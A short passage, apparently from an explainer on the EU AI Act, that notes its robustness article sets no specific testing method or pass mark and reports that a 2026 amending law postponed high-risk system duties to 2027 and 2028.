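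The article covers accidental disturbances and deliberate attacks, but it doesn't prescribe a set of transformations, a search method or a pass mark. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.
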